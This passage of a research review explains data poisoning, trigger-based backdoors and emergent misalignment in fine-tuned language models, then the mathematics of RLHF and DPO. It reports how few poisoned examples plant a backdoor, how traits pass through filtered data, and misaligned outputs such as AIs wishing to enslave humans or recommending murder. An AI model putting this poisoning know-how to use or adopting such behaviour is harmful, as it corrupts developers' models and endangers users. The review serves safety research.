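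The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bowen and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within the same series, while Sun and colleagues compared size groups across families. Grouping the PoisonForge results for poems by family gives a pattern much like Bowen's:

| Family | Mean ASR, from smallest to largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
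| Qwen 3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma 2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

Larger models were usually more susceptible, though Gemma 2 was again the exception. This evidence is only suggestive because each family had so few models. Size most likely has a modest effect, which differences between attacks and model families easily hide.

The effect of model size may also depend on the behaviour. Wan and colleagues found that larger models learned the false James Bond sentiment more readily. But when they used a trigger to ruin the model's output on any task, the smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by only 25.0.

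Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, good or bad, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. To help tell these apart, they suggest testing whether size affects how fast models learn harmless behaviour as much as it affects how fast they learn harmful behaviour.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

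Part of the answer is that, in a single pass through the data, the number of times a model trains on poisoned examples doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama for one pass in batches of 32, so each poisoned example took part in one update and made up 1/32 of that batch. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, each of the 31 or so batches contains about three. With 100 in a dataset of 100,000, nearly 100 of the 3,125 batches contain a poisoned example.

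The percentage of poisoned examples would still matter if the clean examples undid the effect of the poisoned ones. The clean examples mostly don't, probably because they lack the trigger, so the model can fit both kinds of example. This hypothesis can't be the full explanation, because a long run of clean training did weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found in their pretraining experiments that each poisoned sample had less effect when a batch contained more of them. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, a larger clean dataset could slightly help the attacker by spreading the same 100 examples over more updates.

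Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would make up for the extra clean text they train on. This could explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant in pretraining, where the models and their datasets grew together. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because there the dataset grew while the model stayed the same.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically compared a simple classifier that can learn a new feature, such as a detector for the trigger, with one whose features are fixed. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100, they need a trigger ten times as strong for the attack to work equally well on the classifier with fixed features, but only about three times as strong on the one that learns features. Language models learn features too, so this may help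 explain why tiny percentages can work. But the theory covers classifiers much simpler than language models, and the percentage still matters, though less, when the classifier learns features.

### Small models and mild behaviour

Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Bowen and colleagues also tested some larger closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias after five passes, but most of the GPT models did not learn to write insecure code in 2025. OpenAI's moderation system also blocked some of the fine-tuned models.

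Many of the planted behaviours, such as mentioning a year, answering in German or producing gibberish, were mild and easy to spot. They are convenient to study because a program can count them. An attacker would more likely want slanted medical advice or a security hole that looks like an honest mistake. Planting these may take more examples, as it did for the credential-stealing agent. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples.

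The largest fine-tuning dataset in these experiments had about 100,000 examples, while Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe used 9.01 million. If the formula for the German backdoor held at that size, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples than at 100,000. But the formula came from smaller datasets of short questions and answers, and nobody in these studies tested a mix as large and varied as Amazon's.

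## How narrow bad examples produce broad misconduct

The models in PoisonForge learned to mention a chosen item in poems and behaved almost normally on everything else. In emergent misalignment, narrow bad examples instead make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, so a developer who finds bad labels in one task can't assume the damage is limited to that task.

### Insecure code and its controls

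Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in February 2025 and described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The requests never mentioned security, and the responses contained only code. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

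The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, some praised Nazi ideology, and others gave dangerous or illegal advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

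Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model to find out which part of the data mattered. One learned from the same requests paired with secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in response to users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The third learned to stop refusing harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the way the original insecure-code model did.

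The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause this effect. The teaching control is more informative because its labels contained the same vulnerable code. If that code were enough to cause the harm, both models should have become misaligned. An assistant that hides a security hole in somebody's login page harms that person, while one that writes the same code for a security class does what the user asked. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the assistant's response as well as from its words.

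The prompt changes which responses are likely, so this doesn't require the model to judge anybody's motives. When the user asks for vulnerable code, a helpful assistant is likely to write it. When the user asks for a working login page, vulnerable code is more likely to come from a careless or hostile assistant than from a helpful one, so training on it pushes the model towards behaving like such an assistant. The effect depends on the purpose that the prompt and response together imply, not on the real purpose of whoever wrote the example. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to bad training examples, relies on the same effect.

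Another possible explanation is that the teaching examples changed the model less, since vulnerable code is less surprising after a request for it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) offers some evidence against this. Giordani computed the gradients for individual examples from the two datasets in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed, even though the code was identical. The request therefore affects both what the model learns and how much it learns.

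Giordani goes further and describes the two kinds of example as teaching opposite lessons, but his method can't establish this. He subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, the two groups of gradients would seem to point in opposite directions even if they had pointed in mostly the same direction before the subtraction.

The control model that had learned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but didn't give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A developer who only checks that a fine-tuned model refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also made models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger word, which would be even harder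 to notice.

### Bad advice does more than bad code

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they collected a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning it on insecure code. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

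Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on human reviewers, because they would catch the obvious errors first.

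Broad misalignment required a large amount of bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Mild broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was wrong. The poisoning experiments planted one specific behaviour with about 10 to 1,000 examples. An outsider who slips a hundred bad labels into a large dataset is therefore more likely to plant a narrow behaviour than to cause broad misalignment. A misaligned teacher model or a careless supplier could more easily spoil a quarter of a dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad data did more broad damage when it covered more fields.

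The bad examples don't need to contain sentences. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations included many numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned fresh models on about 15,000 of the sequences. These models gave misaligned answers too, mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts.

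Format also affected the insecure-code models. All of them gave misaligned answers more often when asked to write their answers inside a piece of Python, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. A model that passes a test in ordinary chat can therefore fail it in a format closer to its fine-tuning data.

### Features that resemble characters

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for an explanation. Like Chopra, they used a sparse autoencoder, in this case one with 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked out the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. Then they tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes:

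h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down.

Ten features affected misalignment the most. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the others were related to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

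Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens the features that make such advice more likely, including those for nasty characters. Those features also make threats, lies and criminal suggestions more likely, so the whole character appears. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that a feature associated with the ordinary helpful assistant had weakened more than any other in the misaligned models. Strengthening that feature again brought misalignment below 1%.

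In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they steered four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which responds to attempts to talk a chatbot into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for their worst fine-tuned model. In three of the models, steering with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect depends on which feature is used. However, only a fifth of the features they selected as likely causes worked, and how much fine-tuning had changed a feature didn't predict how well it worked.

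Steering shows that a feature can cause misconduct, but fine-tuning might cause it in some other way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closer to testing whether fine-tuning relies on features already in the model. The study identified a small set of directions shared by bad examples from four unrelated fields, all present before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, removing the same directions from the weight updates had almost no effect.

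Vetter and colleagues tried to find where such features come from by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found many stories and fan pages about villains, along with accounts of domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents didn't produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents.

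The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from something about text written by a language model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a hint that the format is enough when they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on Stack Exchange. The most-downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most-upvoted answers, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers shouldn't evoke a villainous persona, so some of the misalignment probably has a different cause.

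### Erosion of earlier safety training

Giordani suggests that fine-tuning may wear away the training that had suppressed bad conduct, rather than create that conduct. He compared three versions of the same Qwen model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one fine-tuned on insecure code. He measured the probability that each gave to a harmful answer in which the AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned model gave it a very low probability, while the other two gave it much higher and strikingly similar probabilities.

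Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their base models question by question, on more than 1,700 questions, and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between their misbehaviour. The base model's tendencies therefore account for roughly a tenth of the variation between questions (0.3² = 0.09). The correlation should be higher if misaligned models were simply reverting to their base models, because the two would then misbehave on the same questions.

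Experiments on models with no safety training are harder to reconcile with this account. OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before further fine-tuning, this version misbehaved in a few narrow areas but not across the test questions. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal GPT-4o did after the same training.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model directly and saw the same thing. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a small web application, where it was hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure code. For example, one answer was both, a script that made the user's browser display an invitation to join a cult. Still, base models trained on insecure code gave many more misaligned answers than those trained on secure code. Neither had any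 safety training to lose, so the erosion of safety training can't be the main cause of emergent misalignment everywhere, although it may add to it in finished assistants.

### Why a general fault may be easier to learn than a narrow one

In "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard", a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Soligo and colleagues asked why training a model on bad medical advice doesn't just teach it to give bad advice about medicine. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found that general misalignment is much easier for a model to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, cite another finding from the paper, that the general solution also consistently has a lower loss on the narrow training data.

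The structure of the data helps explain this. If a dataset contains only bad medical advice, "give bad advice" fits it as well as "give bad advice about medicine" does, and is simpler because the model doesn't also have to learn to limit the behaviour to medicine. The PoisonForge datasets also contained clean examples of other tasks, so spreading the planted behaviour to those tasks would have raised the model's loss. This difference probably explains much of why poisoned models in such experiments stay well behaved outside the target, while models trained only on bad examples do not.

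Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some run would learn the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere. None did to any meaningful degree. In most cases, the further the training loss fell, the worse the model behaved on unrelated questions. But changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention, so other methods may still produce a model that misbehaves only on financial questions.

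This account fits well with the one about characters. Pretraining may have left the model with a direction for "somebody who gives bad answers", and a small move along it would lower the loss quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the research on personas for depending on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's activations. It proposes measuring how similar the base model's representations of the bad data and the test questions already are. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that this similarity matters. Using only the activations a test question produced before fine-tuning, they predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly the model answered it afterwards.

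### Misconduct follows the task more than the topic

Most tests of emergent misalignment ask general questions, which makes it hard to see where the misconduct spreads. To trace this, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations, with a good and a bad response to each prompt. They then fine-tuned a model on the bad responses from one combination at a time and tested it on all 12.

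Misconduct spread more easily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells somebody what to do. A company that finds bad labels in its financial-advice data should therefore test the model's medical advice, which might be more affected than its summaries of financial news.

Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for harm. An answer to an open question about a risky investment can be plausible but ruinous, while a summary of a maths passage can hardly be harmful without being nonsense. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room for harm each prompt left, and prompts with more room did get more misaligned answers. But room for harm is a property of the test prompt, so it should affect every fine-tuned model alike. It therefore can't explain why misconduct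 was usually highest when the test task matched the training task.

They repeated the experiment with a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on harmless, made-up sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers. In one task, the model could give either the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to prefer one answer in every combination of topic and task, then fine-tuned it on the other answer in a single combination. The new preference spread to other combinations, again mainly within the same task, and further for tasks that the model had learned well.

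Because these sequences contain no villains, the result suggests that the effects of narrow training can spread without any persona, simply because a network uses some of the same components for similar tasks. In natural language, personas may help determine what spreads, which would explain why the resulting behaviour so often looks malicious.

Pretraining data also affected how far the behaviour spread, at least for difficult tasks. For the hardest task, increasing the share of alternative answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% raised the later spread to other topics from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

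### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these experiments, somebody could in principle have found the bad examples by reading them, but subliminal learning removes that possibility. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only responses made of numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls had no such effect.

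They then repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666 and 911, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, at least ten times as often as the controls. One control teacher had learned from insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, and its students stayed close to normal. The test questions asked for answers in a list format that resembled the training data, so the rate in ordinary conversation may well be lower.

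Students also became misaligned after training on the misaligned teacher's worked solutions to school maths problems. Cloud and colleagues had discarded every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of misalignment, yet about 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1% for controls. Developers routinely select correct solutions like these for SFT.

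The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model or closely matched ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did pass traits to each other. Showing a model the number lists in its prompt, without any training, had no effect. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls, since a different model, or the same model reading them in a prompt, might be expected to pick up such a message.

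Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the condition. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to close that gap, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is then

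Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and apart from rare exceptions it moves closer. This holds whether the inputs are numbers, poems or noise. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two outputs no longer equals JΔ and the argument fails. The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

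The condition limits the danger for a developer that buys responses from another company's unrelated model, but it does not protect a developer that follows the common practice of training on data written by an earlier version of its own model.

### Distillation from a misaligned teacher

SFT on a teacher's responses is only one way to copy a teacher. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to tokens. Askin and colleagues compared SFT with two kinds of distillation, each of which minimises a different loss:

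- In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the responses, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the sum of KL(teacher ‖ student) over the positions in the response, where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose. The loss is the average of log p(student) − log p(teacher), so training favours tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does.

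Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on bad medical or sports responses, served as teachers. These teachers misbehaved on 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Student models then trained on harmless prompts, either a general set or a set of maths problems.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Student's misalignment after general prompts | Student's misalignment after maths problems |
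| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On general prompts, SFT passed on the least misalignment, probably because the student sees only the tokens the teacher picked. The on-policy result is more surprising, since the student never trained on a word the teacher had written. Askin and colleagues also removed the student's misaligned responses and trained it on the rest, and it ended up just as misaligned. Filtering the text therefore doesn't stop misalignment from spreading when the harmful signal is in the teacher's scores.

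Distillation also let the researchers separate the teacher's effect from that of the text. In one case, a teacher trained to misbehave in medical tutoring scored responses written by a model trained to misbehave in sports summaries. The student then misbehaved on 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts. When the sports summary model was the teacher and the medical tutoring model wrote the responses, the figure was 5.0%. The teacher determined where the student misbehaved, while the choice of data mostly affected how much. In SFT, the same model normally writes the responses and acts as the teacher, so experiments with SFT alone could not have separated these effects.

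"Subliminal" may be too strong a word for the results on general prompts. Some of these prompts asked for advice, and subtly bad advice could have got through the team's strict filtering of the teacher's responses. The transfer was much weaker with maths problems, which leave less room for bad advice, even though there were more than six times as many training examples. Some of the remaining rise might come from fine-tuning itself, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

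### Answer length and other confounds

In the earliest reports, emergent misalignment looked both dramatic and easy to fix. Wang and colleagues, for instance, largely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such reversals were by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again.

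The model became misaligned in the first phase, as others had found. In the second phase it recovered after only 40 safe examples, and in the third it seemed immune to the risky advice. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for this study, were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid and lasting repair was largely an artefact of answer length.

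Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden change in the direction of the LoRA weights, but a later attempt to reproduce that change failed. The weights fluctuated throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

This criticism weakens claims about repair more than it weakens the evidence for emergent misalignment itself. Rao and colleagues don't deny that the effect exists, and the long safe answers were introduced only after it had appeared. Their study used one model and mainly one dataset, but good and bad answers can easily differ in length, tone or detail in other studies too, and a model may learn from those differences.

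Studies also disagree about when misalignment appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so they regard it as a product of overtraining that developers can often avoid by stopping early. Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, in which misalignment began to separate from the control after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at its task. Stopping early would then mean giving up some of the skill the developer wanted. Both findings may hold for the models tested, and a developer can't know in advance whether stopping early will prevent misalignment without losing skill.

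### One score or eight behaviours

Nearly all of these rates come from a handful of questions, with a language model judging the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE that replaces the single rate with eight, one each for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has 3,202 test items, compared with the usual eight questions, and excludes any in the same field as the training data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count as "emergently" misaligned for giving more of it.

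EMERGE compares each model with itself before fine-tuning. If r is the rate of a behaviour before and r′ the rate after, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and averaged the shifts. These are five of the eight:

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception |
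| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma 4 31B became clearly more deceptive, although its average shows almost no effect. The deception figures need careful interpretation because the models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to 77%. Ministral's score may also be inflated, since fine-tuning lowered its general ability by almost 7 percentage points and some of its bad answers could be plain mistakes.

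The original eight questions measure the overall amount of misalignment fairly well. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. The questions are much worse at distinguishing kinds of misalignment. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

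After fine-tuning on the original insecure-code data, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on those questions, while discrimination rose by 0.18. Together with the results from Schreiber and Goldstein, this suggests that insecure code does not typically lead open models to give answers like GPT-4o's about enslaving humanity. EMERGE also found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility.

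### What survives the criticism

The comparison between bad examples and matching good ones has held up best. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good responses for 12 of their 13 datasets, and these models hardly shifted. Vetter and colleagues found the same with the older questions. Their models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and less than 0.5% of the time after training on good advice on the same subjects. Differences in answer length could account for some of this gap, but length alone seems unlikely to make a model recommend crimes.

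The result of the teaching control also still holds, although it comes mostly from one dataset that barely affects many open models. Repeating the control with bad advice, in several models and with answers of equal length, would better test whether the implied purpose matters as much as Betley and colleagues believe.

The effect is not universal, and it does not always grow with model size. Qwen3.8 27B learned from all 13 datasets with virtually no change in its conduct, and the other recent model, Gemma 4 31B, changed much less than most. Newer models may be more resistant, but the Qwen result has another possible explanation. Only a quarter of that model's layers use ordinary attention, and the LoRA setup did not train the corresponding parts of the other layers. Fine-tuning all of its weights on the same data would show whether the model is resistant or whether LoRA left out the parts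 that matter.

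## How preference-based training differs, and whether it is harder to poison

The model learned almost all the harmful behaviour described so far by imitating responses. In preference-based training, it learns instead from choices between responses. An attacker who can corrupt only those choices has less control over what the model writes, but in several experiments this was still enough to poison the model.

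### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to agree with them. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that annotators' choices depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

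If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, annotators should pick A 88% of the time. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all comparisons.

Next, the language model writes its own responses to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An RL algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

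Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. β sets how heavily training penalises differences between the two models' probabilities (the KL term). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as the balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. If β is too low, the model can over-optimise, exploiting flaws in the reward model to get high scores for poor text.

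The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point more than another has its odds multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000.

### DPO: the same goal without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged that formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

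The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

A developer can minimise the DPO loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling, so in practice DPO looks much like SFT. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model in the loss serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

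Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that shrinks as the model's implicit reward for the chosen response rises relative to that for the rejected one. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the two rewards are equal, and falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response's reward is 3 points higher. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

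### Four differences from SFT

| | SFT | RLHF | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a label means | Give this response | This response is better than that one | This response is better than that one |
| Who writes the text the model learns from | The author of the example | The model itself, during RL | Whoever wrote the two responses, often other models |
| Does training push bad responses down? | Only as a side effect of raising the label | Yes, if the model produces them and they score badly | Yes, the rejected response in each pair |
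| What holds the model near its start | Nothing in the loss | The KL penalty | The reference model in the loss |

A preference comparison makes a weaker claim than an SFT label. If both answers to a question about medicines are wrong, an annotator still has to mark one as better. SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model to give it, whereas the comparison teaches the model only that the other answer is worse.

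DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the chosen and rejected responses, so training can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected response's falls further. The lost probability then goes to text that nobody compared. DPO is therefore better suited to moving a model away from something than to teaching it exactly what to write.

### Forgetting and generalisation

SFT uses teacher forcing, so the model learns to continue the dataset's text, but in use it continues its own. One early mistake can put it in a context it never trained on, where it is likely to make more. Jiang and colleagues note that behaviour cloning has the same problem. In RL the model trains on its own text, including its mistakes, but it may have to explore a lot to find a good response that a demonstration would have shown it immediately.

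Researchers often summarise the difference by saying that SFT memorises and RL generalises. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested this with a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In a second version, used only for testing, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that had memorised the old values would fail. The team ran SFT on two open models and then RL with PPO. The success rates on the second version were:

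| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

RL recovered about three quarters of what Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, though both models got somewhat worse at the original game. Neither model did better than it had early in SFT, so stopping SFT sooner would have worked at least as well on this test. When SFT went on too long, RL could no longer repair the damage. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores abilities that SFT damaged and does not create new ones.

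This is limited evidence from an early draft about one card game, with low scores throughout. RL always began from a model that had been through SFT, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the two methods. The results also fit poorly with a popular explanation that RL forgets less because it changes the model less, since SFT and RL rotated the main directions of the weight matrices by almost the same angles.

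Jiang and colleagues also favour neither method. Their survey of applied work from 2023 to 2025 found that researchers increasingly combine SFT and RL, and it recommends adding the SFT loss to RL when a model needs to memorise new knowledge. It also cites work in which penalising wrong answers alone often matched or beat standard RL on reasoning tasks. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty, so some of RL's advantage may come from the penalty and not from training on the model's own text.

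On-policy training doesn't guarantee good conduct either, as the distillation experiments by Askin and colleagues showed.

### How good comparisons outvote bad ones

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good response or a bad one to some prompt. Annotators compare the two 100 times and choose the bad one 10 times. SFT on the 100 chosen responses would lead the model to give the bad one about 10% of the time, because SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data.

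For DPO, let m = β log(π(good) / π(bad)). The two responses start out equally likely, so the reference model's terms cancel and the total loss is

−90 log σ(m) − 10 log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.9, which gives m = ln 9, or about 2.2. The fitted log-ratio is therefore

log(π(good) / π(bad)) = ln 9 / β

At β = 0.1, a common setting, (ln 9)/β is about 22, which makes the good response 3.5 billion times as likely as the bad one. RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, because the gap between the two rewards is then also ln 9.

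SFT divides the probability in proportion to the votes, while preference-based training with a small β gives nearly all of it to the majority:

| Comparisons that favour the bad response | Bad responses after SFT | Bad responses after DPO at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 98.3% |

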